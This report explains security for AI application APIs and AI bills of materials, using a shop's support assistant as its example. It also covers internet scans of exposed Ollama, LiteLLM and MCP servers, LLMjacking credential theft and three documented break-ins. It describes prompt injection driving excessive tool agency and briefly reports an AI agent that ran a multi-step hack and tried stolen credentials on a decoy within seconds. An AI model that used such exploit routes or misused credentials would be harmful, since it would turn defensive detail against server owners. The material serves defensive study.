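# Security of AI Application APIs and AI Bills of Materials

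## How an AI application is called and what it is built from

An application programming interface (API) is the set of commands through which one piece of software requests data or work from another. Customers and other programs reach an AI application through one API, and the application reaches models, databases and tools through others. A bill of materials is a parts list, and an AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the software packages, models, datasets and AI services that make up an AI application. API security grew out of web security, while bills of materials came to software from manufacturing. AI applications bring the two fields together because many of their parts run on someone else's computers and are available only through an API.

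### One message, six endpoints

An online shop might run a customer-support assistant on its website. A customer asks it where order 4471 is and whether it is too late to return it.

The browser sends the question to the shop's public API endpoint, a network address where a program accepts requests and returns answers. The assistant's code first passes the text to a small language model on the shop's own machines. The shop downloaded an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download and run, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on old support tickets and a public dataset of customer questions. An inference server, the software that loads a model's weights and answers requests with its output, makes the model available to the rest of the system. The small model labels the message as a question about delivery and returns. The code then searches a document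 database for passages of the returns policy close in meaning to the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

To write the reply, the shop rents a larger commercial model that a provider hosts. The assistant's code bundles the question, the policy passages, standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends them to an AI gateway, a proxy that the shop runs between its applications and several model providers. The gateway holds the providers' keys, attaches the right one and forwards the request. The model first returns a structured request to look up order 4471. It has no access to the shop's records, so the assistant's code calls the order-lookup tool and sends the result back to the model through the gateway. The model then writes the reply that the customer reads.

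The customer saw one endpoint, but the message passed through six: the public address, the inference server, the document database, the gateway, the provider's endpoint and the order-lookup tool. In *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems*, published by the US standards institute NIST and updated in March 2026, Chandramouli and Butcher (2025) see no meaningful distinction between internal and external callers. They recommend the same five controls for every API communication, not just those at the public address: encrypting the traffic, authenticating the calling service, authorising that service, authenticating the end user, and authorising that user for the particular resource.

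### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller is allowed to do. The order-lookup tool needs both for the assistant, which calls it, and for the customer behind the call. If the tool authenticates only the assistant, it can check only whether the assistant is allowed to read orders. The assistant is allowed to read all of them because it serves every customer, so a customer who types another customer's order number could receive that person's address.

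Chandramouli and Butcher distinguish three kinds of authorisation failure, any of which could occur in the tool. With missing authorisation, the tool returns any order to any program inside the shop's network. With incorrect authorisation, it checks the wrong identity, permission or order. With insufficient authorisation, the check correctly succeeds because the customer owns order 4471, but the record also contains an internal fraud score that no customer should see. Authorising individual fields separately from the record that contains them prevents this last failure.

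The gateway usually authenticates to the model provider with an API key, a secret string the provider uses to identify the caller and choose which account to bill. The provider checks only that the caller has the key, so anyone who copies the shop's key can make requests as the shop. Attackers exploit this in LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense.

Keeping the keys in a gateway means the shop's applications never hold them, so a leak from one application's code exposes no provider key. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend a similar arrangement, an egress gateway that authenticates internal callers and exchanges their internal identities for the credentials that an outside service expects. The main danger they identify is the "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged caller tricks into using its authority on the caller's behalf.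 If the shop's marketing team had its own application and a smaller account with the same provider, a gateway that wrongly matched that application to the support team's key would let it spend the support team's budget. Chandramouli and Butcher prefer separate gateways, ideally one per application, so that each holds few credentials that could be mixed up, though this loses some of the convenience of a central gateway.

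### Where OWASP's two lists fall along the path

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of common weaknesses that many developers use as a starting point. Two apply here, one for APIs and one for applications built on large language models. The API list dates from 2023, and Axway (2026), a software vendor, still described that edition as the latest at the start of 2026. OWASP (2026) released the current edition of the language model list in August 2026. The entries below are sorted roughly by the part of the assistant where each weakness would most naturally appear, with its rank in brackets.

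| Part of the assistant | API list, 2023 | Language-model list, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public endpoint | Broken authentication (2); unrestricted resource consumption (4) | Prompt injection (1); unbounded consumption (6) |
| Document database | Server-side request forgery (7), if it imports pages from addresses that users supply | Sensitive information disclosure (2); vector and embedding weaknesses (9) |
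| Fine-tuned model and inference server | Security misconfiguration (8); improper inventory management (9) | Data and model poisoning (5) |
| Gateway and hosted model | Unsafe consumption of APIs (10) | Supply chain (4); hidden context exposure (8) |
| Order-lookup tool | Broken authorisation for objects (1), their properties (3) and functions (5); unrestricted access to sensitive business flows (6) | Excessive agency (3) |
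| Reply to the customer | | Misinformation (7); improper output handling (10) |

Several entries could fit in more than one row. Prompt injection, text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions, can arrive in the customer's message or in a document that the database returns. It would do the most damage through the order-lookup tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* traces excessive agency to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. If the shop's developers also let the lookup tool cancel orders, because the same internal API offered that function, a manipulated model output could cancel one. OWASP advises cutting back the tools, their functions and their permissions. The tool itself should check whose order it is, because no wording in the chat can alter a check made there.

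The 2026 edition treats hidden context exposure as a distinct risk. Hidden context includes the standing instructions and tool descriptions sent with every request. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, developers should assume that users can discover this text, keep passwords and tokens out of it, and not rely on it alone to enforce a policy. Instructing the model to discuss only the customer's own orders therefore does not replace the ownership check.

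Cost appears on both lists. A short message can trigger a long and expensive answer. Chandramouli and Butcher describe accidental overuse of expensive AI APIs as a common problem among organisations that adopt AI. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth in the 2026 list. OWASP's basic defence is a quota on requests from each source, which the shop could enforce at the public endpoint and again at the gateway.

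Prompt injection's first place in OWASP's 2026 ranking reflects expert judgement about danger, not measured frequency. OWASP's project leaders tested the ranking against thousands of real incidents, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten by incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean cases reach public databases. That may well be right, but incident counts would also be low if successful attacks were rarer than practitioners fear. For sensitive information disclosure, practitioners' views and the incident record agree closely.

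### The parts list for ordinary software

The assistant is built from many components, most of which the shop did not write. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of those components and how they depend on one another.

*A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) traces the bill of materials to engineering drawings of the First World War that itemised the parts of weapons. In the 1960s IBM turned such lists into a hierarchical database to track the parts of the Apollo spacecraft. Software developers adopted the practice much later, at first because they were reusing so much open-source code that they needed to know its licence terms. The first version of SPDX, a standard format for describing software packages, appeared in 2011. OWASP released a second format, CycloneDX, in 2018 for security purposes. In May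 2021 a US executive order pushed suppliers to federal agencies towards software bills of materials (SBOMs), and that July the US telecommunications agency NTIA published a list of their minimum elements.

Five months later, in December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library, which showed why these lists are useful. Zhang and colleagues cite a count of more than 10 million software projects that contained the flaw through a hidden dependency. A direct dependency is a component that the shop's developers chose. An indirect one is included because another component needs it, and the developers may never have heard of it. When someone announces a flaw, the shop urgently needs to know whether the affected component is anywhere in its system, and in which version. If it has an SBOM for each application, it can search those records. Otherwise, staff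 have to inspect every machine or wait for each supplier to reply.

The current baseline is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with 17 partner bodies to replace the 2021 document. An SBOM lists each component's name, producer, version, identifiers, licence and dependency relationships. Programs use the identifiers to look up the component in databases of known flaws, because names alone vary too much. Each entry also includes a hash, a short value computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. A matching hash shows that the shop is running the listed file, but not that the file is safe.

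The 2026 minimum for SBOMs adds hashes. For five years, an SBOM could meet the baseline by naming a component and its version without identifying the exact file, a serious gap when the concern is malicious replacement. Another revision is the explicit marking of unknown information. An empty dependency field could mean that a component has no dependencies or that nobody checked, and a defender searching for a vulnerability like Log4Shell needs to know which. CISA does not present the document as a new legal requirement or SBOMs as a cure for all supply-chain problems.

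### Why a model is not just another library

The fine-tuned model on the shop's inference server fits this scheme awkwardly. A programming library is code that people wrote and can read. A flaw in it is usually in particular lines, which the maintainers can correct in a new version. A model is mostly a very large file of numbers (its weights). Its behaviour comes from the data its developers trained it on, and reviewers cannot work out what it will do by reading the weights line by line as they would source code.

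Suppose the shop trains two versions of its small model with identical code, one on a clean copy of the public dataset and one on a copy that an attacker has altered. Both versions would have the same list of software packages. Their weight files would have different hashes, but hashes differ after any retraining, so the difference would not show which model was bad. To find out, the shop would need a record of which copy of the data each model was trained on. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, from the previous edition of its language-model list, similarly notes that traditional concerns centre on code flaws and dependencies, while machine learning adds third-party models and data that someone may have tampered with or poisoned.

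The missing information can be organised under lineage and provenance. Lineage is the chain of earlier models or datasets from which a model or dataset was derived. The shop's model descends from the open-weight model, the old tickets and the public dataset, and each of those may have ancestors of its own. Provenance is the record of where a component came from, who made it and how. Even a true lineage statement is of little use to a defender if anyone could have written it. Software engineers faced this problem earlier, and Zhang and colleagues describe one response, SLSA, a framework Google introduced in 2021. Its core is build provenance, which is verifiable data on who built a piece of software, how they built it and from what inputs. For a model, the inputs would have to include the training data.

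An AI system still needs an ordinary SBOM alongside these additions, because its inference server is conventional software with conventional dependencies. CISA applies its minimum elements to AI systems as it does to other software, but leaves AI-specific additions out of scope. The standard formats began to cover models and datasets in 2023, when CycloneDX added fields for them. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* in 2025, and the G7 partners issued a list of minimum fields for AI in May 2026.

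The hosted commercial model is harder to record than the small one because the shop never receives the file and so has nothing to hash. The shop knows the provider, the model's name, perhaps a version label, and the address its gateway sends requests to. The provider can replace the weights, change its own hidden instructions or add a filter, and the shop's code will run as before while the answers change. Some providers offer dated versions and promise to keep them stable, which helps, but the shop cannot check that promise by examining a file. Regular test questions may catch a large shift in behaviour, but they only sample the model's behaviour and cannot prove which model is running.

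### Services as components

A bill of materials that listed only the files on the shop's own machines would omit the hosted model that writes the replies. Guidance has moved towards including such services. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man's *Artificial intelligence supply chain vulnerabilities* treats the model as a supply-chain component whether an organisation downloads it or uses it hosted, and includes hosting platforms, APIs and connected tools. CISA likewise allows components to be AI systems or software that a supplier runs as a cloud service. Both of OWASP's lists cover this dependency, one as "unsafe consumption of APIs" and the other as a supply-chain risk. The API entry concerns developers who trust data from another company's service more than user input. The supply-chain entry also covers how that service, or the model inside it, was built.

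Chandramouli and Butcher observe that most organisations have gaps in their API inventories. They say the usual causes are "shadow" APIs, which a team sets up for testing or a quick fix and never documents, and "zombie" APIs, which a newer system has replaced but nobody has switched off. An undocumented inference server that a developer started for a trial would be a shadow API. They recommend an inventory that records each API's specification, its owner and details of how it is running, such as network addresses and traffic.

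The AI gateway belongs in both the API inventory and the SBOM. The shop must defend it as an endpoint, because it holds keys that others could use at the shop's expense. It is also software with a version, a producer and dependencies, any of which may be faulty or malicious. If a supplier announces that one release of the gateway was compromised, the shop can check the SBOM to see whether it installed that release, and the API inventory to find where the gateway is running and who is responsible for it. An affected shop then has to replace every key the gateway held, but neither CISA's component fields nor Chandramouli and Butcher's inventory includes a list of those keys.

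## What internet scans show about unprotected AI endpoints

An endpoint that an organisation has forgotten may still be open to the whole internet. Researchers scan for such endpoints by sending short requests to a very large number of addresses and recording which machines answer, and how. Since 2025, these scans have found tens of thousands of inference servers that answer requests from anyone, and several hundred AI gateways that accept an administrator key printed in a public setup guide.

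### How a scan recognises an AI service

Researchers at the networking company Cisco describe a two-stage scan. The scanner first looks for machines that respond on the port, or numbered channel, that a model-serving program uses by default. The default port is 11434 for Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, and 8000 for vLLM, another inference server. The reply often includes a banner, a line of text that identifies the software. The scanner then queries each machine to check whether it requires credentials. Zenity Labs, which studies AI agent security, calls self-hosted model servers discoverable by design, because their ports are predictable and their endpoints are well known.

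An open port alone is not enough to identify an AI server, since unrelated programs also use port 8000. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) therefore counted a server only if it gave a reply typical of the software and showed evidence of a model. The study covered mostly routers and similar devices on IPv6, the newer and much larger internet address system, and confirmed a single Ollama server. This result is weak evidence about exposure elsewhere, because few people run language models on routers.

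Many researchers query search engines such as Shodan, FOFA and Censys, which continuously scan the internet and index the replies, rather than running their own scans. The security vendor Intruder instead searched the public logs of website certificates for hosts whose names began with "ai." or "llm." or matched popular AI software, and collected just over two million hosts.

Probing a server can do harm. Reading its list of models puts almost no load on it, but asking a model to write text uses the owner's hardware, and a test deletion could destroy someone's work. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to publicly accessible endpoints and to requests they describe as read-only and non-destructive. They did not try to get past a login, exploit a flaw or read private data, and they probed samples of the servers they found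 to avoid burdening all of them. These limits also restrict the findings, since the study could not show that deletion works without deleting something.

### What the servers answered

Hou and colleagues chose 15 programs for running language models or building applications on them, and searched FOFA for each program's default port, page title and typical headers. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services, 155,423 of them Ollama. They then took 158 API endpoints from the programs' documentation and, for each program, sent requests without credentials to a sample of services, aiming for a 5% margin of error at 95% confidence.

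The total is only a rough count of language model services. It includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks and 4,526 FastAPI pages, which are general programming tools that may have nothing to do with language models. Another 6,206 of the counted services shared one domain name and two internet addresses, so they may not all be separate.

Of the 384 sampled Ollama services, 309 (80.47%) answered requests without credentials, compared with 10 of 362 for vLLM and 2 of 381 for Open WebUI, a chat interface often put in front of Ollama. A gap this wide suggests the software's defaults are to blame more than careless owners, though outdated or misidentified entries may explain some of the low figures.

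For Ollama, the study also broke the results down by operation:

| Operation | Answered, of 384 | What a stranger could gain |
|---|---|---|
| List models | 289 (75.26%) | Knowledge of what the server runs and perhaps what it is for |
| Pull (download) a model | 256 (66.67%) | A way to make the server fetch files from an address the stranger chooses, and to fill its disk |
| Generate text | 220 (57.29%) | Free use of the owner's hardware |
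| Push (upload) a model | 208 (54.17%) | Possibly a copy of private weights |
| Delete a model | 109 (28.39%) | The power to stop any application that relies on it |
| Copy a model | 80 (20.83%) | A duplicate under another name |
| Create a model | 33 (8.59%) | A model of the stranger's own making on the owner's server |

In the worst case for the online shop, a stranger would delete the fine-tuned model and install another under the same name, gaining control over how the assistant sorts customers' messages. The assistant's code requests the model by name, so it would keep running without an error. Comparing the model file's hash with the one in the bill of materials would reveal the swap.

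A server can answer a request without carrying it out, and nobody deleted 109 models. The differences in answer rates may well come from how the researchers formed each request. Hou and colleagues interpret the lower rates for deleting, copying and creating as partial lockdowns. That is doubtful, because owners have little reason to block requests for Ollama's version number, yet servers answered only 2.34% of them. Ollama's local API also has no login (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*), so a server that lists its models for a stranger would probably let that stranger delete them.

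Sources disagree about whether Ollama exposes its API publicly by default. Hou and colleagues write that it does, but SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys, found that Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on until someone changes a setting. Cornelißen supports the second account but notes that many people run Ollama in Docker, which packages programs into isolated containers, and that the example Docker command in Ollama's documentation opens the port to other machines. Docker also routes that traffic around ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, so the server can stay public even after its owner blocks the port in ufw.

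### Five counts of one program

Later scans of Ollama give very different totals. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack repeated a Shodan query that Cisco's Talos research group had run seven months earlier and got about 22 times as many results. The security company Rapid7 ran the most recent scan, in November 2026.

| Scan | Period | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, through FOFA | April 2025 | 155,423 |
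| Cisco Talos, through Shodan | September 2025 | 1,139 |
| SentinelOne and Censys | 293 days of scanning | 175,108 |
| insecurestack, through Shodan | April 2026 | more than 25,000 |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

These figures cannot be read as a trend. SentinelOne counted hosts over most of a year; 36% of them appeared only once, and a persistent core of 23,000 produced most of the activity. According to insecurestack, Shodan has probably become better at recognising Ollama, but not by enough to explain the whole increase.

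Decoy servers, or honeypots, also distort the counts. Researchers set them up to look vulnerable so that they can watch who attacks them. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 honeypots posing as misconfigured LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers. A scan that doesn't recognize them as decoys counts them as 14 real misconfigured servers. According to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, Rapid7 warns that exposure statistics should leave out likely decoys.

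Censys's own count covers much more than Ollama. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*, reports that Censys found 164,088 internet-facing servers running AI-related software in October 2025 and 267,915 nine months later, 63% more. Because Censys used the same search engine both times, this is better evidence of growth than a comparison between different scanners. The largest group, 113,926 servers, ran n8n, a program that connects AI models to services such as Slack and stores the credentials for them. About 77,000 of those ran a version with at least one recently disclosed critical flaw. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI*, notes that the findings do not show whether attackers could exploit these installations.

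An IP address also doesn't reveal who is responsible for a server. In SentinelOne's data, 56% of hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, a category that includes home internet providers, and 16% or 19%, depending on the method, could not be classified. A scan may record an open server on a student's spare computer and one running a company's document assistant identically.

### Signs of earlier visitors

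Rapid7's scan also examined the servers' lists of models. When a stranger downloads or creates a model on an Ollama server, its name stays in the list. Cornelißen reports that 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%) had entries that suggested outside access. Markers such as "zzvitals-beacon", some containing the server's own address, appeared on 3,091 servers, and 1,817 servers listed models downloaded from a bare internet address. GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were listed together on 1,190 servers, and were probably small models that someone had renamed. Some markers dated from June and were still there in November, so the owners had apparently not noticed for five months.

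This is stronger evidence than an open port because it suggests that somebody had already used the access, though it does not establish harm. On 55 servers, encoded names pointed to password files, cloud settings and similar targets, but Rapid7 could not tell whether anyone had obtained the files. Decoys are designed to attract visitors and would also collect such markers, so the 54.8% depends partly on how many decoys were in the sample.

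About 79% of the servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's paid cloud service rather than on the server itself. If the owner has signed in, a stranger could use such a model at the owner's expense without exploiting any flaw. Rapid7 sent no requests to the models, so it does not know how many servers were signed in.

### The key in the setup guide

LiteLLM is an open-source AI gateway, the same kind of program that holds the shop's provider keys. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) describes a test that the security company Wiz ran in February 2026 and published that September. Wiz found 3,074 gateways through Shodan, and 294 of them accepted the example "master key", the administrator credential, from LiteLLM's setup guide. On 191 of these, nobody had set a key, so any value would have worked. The other 103 still used the example key.

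The 191 gateways with no master key were open because LiteLLM checked callers' credentials only if the operator had set that key. In releases earlier than 1.82.0-stable, anyone who could reach such a gateway had full administrator rights.

An administrator can read the API key for every model provider the gateway uses, which is all that LLMjacking requires. The same access exposes the prompts and replies passing through the gateway and any internal tools connected to it. Wiz's tests also reached into the cloud account. LiteLLM lets administrators define routes to any address without checking whether the target is internal, so Wiz could reach the service that issues cloud credentials to the gateway's machine. The Hacker News found no report of anyone doing this to a real deployment, but eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that Wiz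 has seen attackers searching for master keys.

Wiz and LiteLLM's maintainers disagree about how serious this is. Wiz also found a flaw that let it run code with full control inside the gateway's container. The maintainers scored the flaw's severity at 2.1 out of 10 because an attacker would first need a highly privileged account. But on a gateway that accepts the example key, any visitor can get that level of access. The project's security policy also excludes attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as not setting a master key. The score and the policy are each reasonable on their own, but together they leave operators to discover this danger themselves.

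The share of gateways that accept the key today is unknown. A second scan in August found more than 85,000 instances, but Wiz believes most were decoys or test systems. The February sample may also have included some, and a decoy would be expected to accept a well-known default key. On 9 September, the setup guide still showed the example, above a comment telling operators to replace it.

### Servers that offer tools

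Many AI applications reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a program to ask a server which tools it offers and then call them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) checked 7,973 live servers and found that 40.55% had no authentication, 29% used fixed tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password.

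*Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of the 414 servers it audited (91.8%) lacked OAuth, though servers without OAuth may still use another form of authentication. By the same measure, the larger study's figure would be about 70%, and many of those servers required a token. Such tokens may offer little protection, since they were often predictable or empty in the cases *Exposed by Design* reported to developers. A Mysterium VPN scan, described by Paganini (2026) in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, found an HTTP authentication gate on only 2% of 36,769 AI endpoints, but it may have missed logins built into the applications themselves.

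The access an open tool server gives to strangers depends on its tools. *Exposed by Design* found 687 tools, across 640 servers, that required no credentials and whose names or descriptions indicated they could run operating-system commands. If those descriptions are accurate, a stranger can control the machine as well as the model. But a server that only searches public documentation may be open on purpose. The larger study tested a random selection of its open servers and reported one that returned real sensitive data.

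### Closing what the scans found

By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. To use it from a second computer, the owner has to open the port, and because Ollama has no login, anyone who can reach that port can use the server. Hou and colleagues recommend that developers require authentication or confirmation for sensitive endpoints, even during local testing. Until Ollama does so, owners can put the server behind a private network or a proxy that requires a login. Cornelißen warns that the sample proxy configuration in Ollama's documentation only forwards requests, so owners have to add the login themselves.

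To avoid example secrets, an installer can generate a long random key, and a gateway can refuse to start if its key is missing or has been published. Operators of existing LiteLLM gateways can change the key without upgrading, which blocks every attack route in Wiz's report that depends on having the key.

Most applications need only a few of a server's functions. The shop's assistant uses its small model to label messages, so a proxy could pass those requests and block any that pull, push, delete or create models. Staff would manage models over a separate internal network. Cornelißen also recommends restricting outgoing connections to the model registries the owner uses, which would stop a stranger from making the server download a model from elsewhere.

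These measures protect only the servers that somebody remembers. Censys chief executive Zakir Durumeric told Sabin that companies were struggling to keep track of their software even before employees began building AI applications. An owner can check things that an outside scan cannot show, such as what data a server can reach and whether it is a decoy. Cornelißen suggests querying one's own server from a different network, including over IPv6 and through any domain names or tunnels, and remembering rented machines set up "just for testing". The owner should then compare the models on the server with those the team installed, which requires a record of the installations. A match is reassuring but not conclusive, because a visitor who can add a model can also delete its entry.

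## What break-in investigations and decoy servers show about stolen keys and gateways

In 2026, researchers investigating break-ins and researchers running decoy servers both found attackers going after the credentials that AI applications use to access paid models, often through the gateway that stores them. Both methods reveal what attackers do, while internet scans count the endpoints that attackers could use.

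### From a stolen key to a resold subscription

Sysdig, a cloud security company, documented the first LLMjacking attacks in 2024 and named them after cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on someone else's machines. Early attackers used models that the victim had already enabled. Later that year, some attackers began enabling models themselves, and CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate* put the potential cost at more than $100,000 a day.

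Victims have since received bills of that size. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November by its threat intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident-response business, draws on several break-ins that Mandiant handled that year. According to the report's main figures, quoted in Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026), fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day and totalled up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access.

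The thieves usually started with a cloud identity credential, which can open much of a company's cloud account, rather than a key for one AI model. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) lists the routes Google described, including a misconfigured key for a service account (an identity that belongs to a program), a stolen token for private code repositories, and AI keys that developers had left in public repositories. One group built a fake portal that asked visitors to paste in an active access token. Providers issue these tokens after login, so the thieves needed neither the password nor the second login step.

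Thieves then test what they have. One group sent requests for a single token of output, the unit of text by which providers bill, and the victim's detection tools missed these requests (David, 2026, *LLMjacking*). O RLY CYBER (2026), summarising research by the monitoring company Datadog, describes tools that confirm a key is active, list the models it can reach, send a tiny prompt and sometimes check the account's remaining credit.

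In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had never enabled the AI service and the attackers turned it on, so even a company that uses no AI can be billed for it. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes how one attacker got around usage controls by repeatedly creating and deleting short-lived service accounts. The attacker also watched the provider's billing page to see how much the victim owed.

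Some thieves use the access themselves and others sell it. Resellers run illicit gateways, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", that pool stolen credentials, meter each customer's use and hide where requests come from. They work much like the online shop's own gateway, and one actor ran ordinary open-source gateway software. A reseller called Jet Night advertised unlimited use for about $60 a month, when a legitimate equivalent typically costs $100 to $250. Duggan attributes more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours to Jet Night, at least 17 a second, and nearly $1 million in costs passed to one victim. Neither Duggan nor Sugue makes clear whether the whole sum came from those eight hours. Covering a $1 million bill would take more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60, which fits Google's belief that Jet Night depends on stolen keys.

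The press accounts agree on these figures, but they all repeat Google's report, so they don't independently confirm it. Duggan points out that Google gave no number of victims and no total loss. The sums come from large cases that Google selected, so they can't be used to work out an average. Mandiant also sees only the companies that call it in, and a small firm that loses $300 is unlikely to do so. In Duggan's own earlier example, which is somewhat less extreme, a stolen key cost a non-profit that evaluates AI about $600,000 over three weeks, or nearly $29,000 a day.

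### Three break-ins that Microsoft investigated

Google's cases mostly concern cloud accounts. Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe three break-ins that Microsoft traced on AI systems themselves. One system was a LiteLLM gateway. Another ran RAGFlow, which searches documents and passes relevant passages to a model, and the third ran Kestra, which carries out automated workflows.

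| System | Microsoft's assessment of how the attackers entered | What they took or used |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | High confidence that they exploited the exposed gateway, probably through a known pair of flaws | Provider keys, the master key, database records, computing power |
| RAGFlow | High confidence that they exploited the exposed application, low confidence about which flaw | Provider keys that staff entered after the break-in |
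| Kestra | High confidence in a flaw that bypassed the login, CVE-2026-49869 | Secrets from neighbouring containers, computing power |

The confidence levels differ because Microsoft's monitoring could not always show which part of a program had failed. It did show which program had launched the attackers' commands, and an AI gateway has little reason to launch a command shell. In RAGFlow, though, all the suspect code ran inside one process, and several published flaws could have let the attackers in. For Kestra, Microsoft names the flaw with high confidence in its detailed account but calls it only "relevant public vulnerability context" in its summary, so the identification is less firm than the table suggests.

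On the LiteLLM machine, the attackers first read the gateway's environment variables, the settings that a program receives when it starts. These contained the model providers' keys, the gateway's master key, and the address and password of its database. The attackers used the database password to copy the model settings and the virtual keys, which a gateway issues to its callers so that the callers never receive the provider's key. They also installed a cryptocurrency miner, removed other criminals' miners and left themselves a way to log in again.

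Most of this damage came from the gateway's position. An intruder there would get the credentials of every team and every provider account behind it, whereas an intruder in the shop's order-lookup tool would get only that tool's secrets. The intruder could also use the provider keys from anywhere without going through the gateway, so the shop could still be paying for the intruder's requests a week after wiping the machine.

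The RAGFlow attackers altered the application's start-up code so that it sent them a copy of the key whenever someone configured a model provider. The change survived restarts and suppressed its own errors. If an owner had noticed strange charges and entered a replacement key on the same settings page, the attackers would have received that key too. Microsoft saw no mining on this system.

Kestra runs tasks by design, so anyone who gets past its login can run commands without exploiting another flaw. This installation also had access to Docker's control channel. The attackers used it to read the environment variables of other containers on the machine, then started a miner.

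Three cases cannot show how common such break-ins are, and Microsoft does not explain how it chose them. Microsoft also sells the monitoring product whose alerts fill much of the post, which may well have influenced which cases it published. Still, the sequence of commands is detailed enough for other defenders to look for on their own machines. Other investigators have seen similar attacks. *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in July that attackers were using gateways for mining. Bedrock is the service through which Amazon's cloud customers rent models.

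### How two flaws made one way in

CVE-2026-42271 is a publicly known flaw in a LiteLLM feature for testing MCP tool servers. To test a server on the same machine, the gateway had to start it, and a caller could make the gateway run a different command instead. Callers had to log in, but LiteLLM did not adequately restrict which commands they could run.

CVE-2026-48710 was a flaw in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM is built on. Starlette failed to validate the host header, the part of a web request that names the site the caller wants. In some configurations, this could weaken the login check in front of the test feature. An attacker needed a valid key to exploit the LiteLLM flaw alone, but combining the two flaws could let an anonymous visitor run commands on the gateway's machine. Microsoft considers the LiteLLM break-in consistent with the use of both flaws but has not confirmed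 that the attackers used them.

A team that followed only LiteLLM's security notices could have missed the second flaw, but an SBOM for the gateway would have listed Starlette and its version.

Attackers have exploited other flaws in LiteLLM. Because of CVE-2026-59822, a gateway meant to pass login tokens to another service accepted any token as proof of login, and eSecurity Planet reports that attackers tried one-character tokens. According to Duggan, attackers used CVE-2026-40217, a flaw in how LiteLLM replaced old keys, to turn an ordinary virtual key into an administrator's. Attackers reportedly exploited CVE-2026-42208, a flaw involving the gateway's database, within 36 hours of its disclosure, so weekly patching would probably have been too slow.

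### What arrives at a decoy

A decoy has no legitimate users, so almost everything that reaches it is a scan or an attack. For 90 days, Wiz ran decoys that imitated LiteLLM, MCP servers and several other AI programs. Attackers used CVE-2026-42271 to install a miner, then deleted the installation files to leave less evidence. Some queried the running LiteLLM program for its master key, which would reveal the key even if the owner had never saved it to disk.

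Decoys run by another company, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a supply chain of three linked actors that found open endpoints, checked them and sold the access. Ten months later, Google's investigators described a similar division of labour, based on real break-ins. Because the two companies used different evidence, their agreement is better support than the matching press accounts.

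The fastest thefts involved planted credentials. The security researcher hrbrmstr placed files of canary credentials for Amazon's cloud on decoy servers. These credentials look like real keys, but they allow no useful action and send an alert when someone tries them. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a machine in Tokyo that collected 17 sets on 29 August and within ten seconds was trying them on the cheapest of Amazon's own text models on Bedrock. Five days later, a machine in Brussels took another credential and tried the same model, again after ten seconds. Amazon's systems denied every model request.

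The visitors disguised their requests as traffic from well-known AI companies' web crawlers and looked for the files where popular coding assistants store their keys. Altogether, thieves took 52 or 53 credentials in six days (hrbrmstr gives both numbers). They chose a cheap model, which suggests that they were testing the keys before selling or using them. hrbrmstr could not tell whether one person or several ran the machines.

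Other experiments support the finding about speed. Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an earlier test in which researchers publicly exposed working Amazon keys. Bots checked the keys' permissions and then tried to run models. Faisal's *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (December 2026) reports that an AI agent found a credential tool on one of Amazon's decoy MCP servers and tested the fake credentials within ten seconds.

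Decoys mostly attract automated attackers that try every address they can find. A thief who tricks an employee into pasting a token into a fake portal has no reason to visit a decoy server, and in Google's cases attackers mainly got in through stolen identities of that kind. Decoys therefore show how quickly attackers use an exposed key, but not what share of real losses begins with one.

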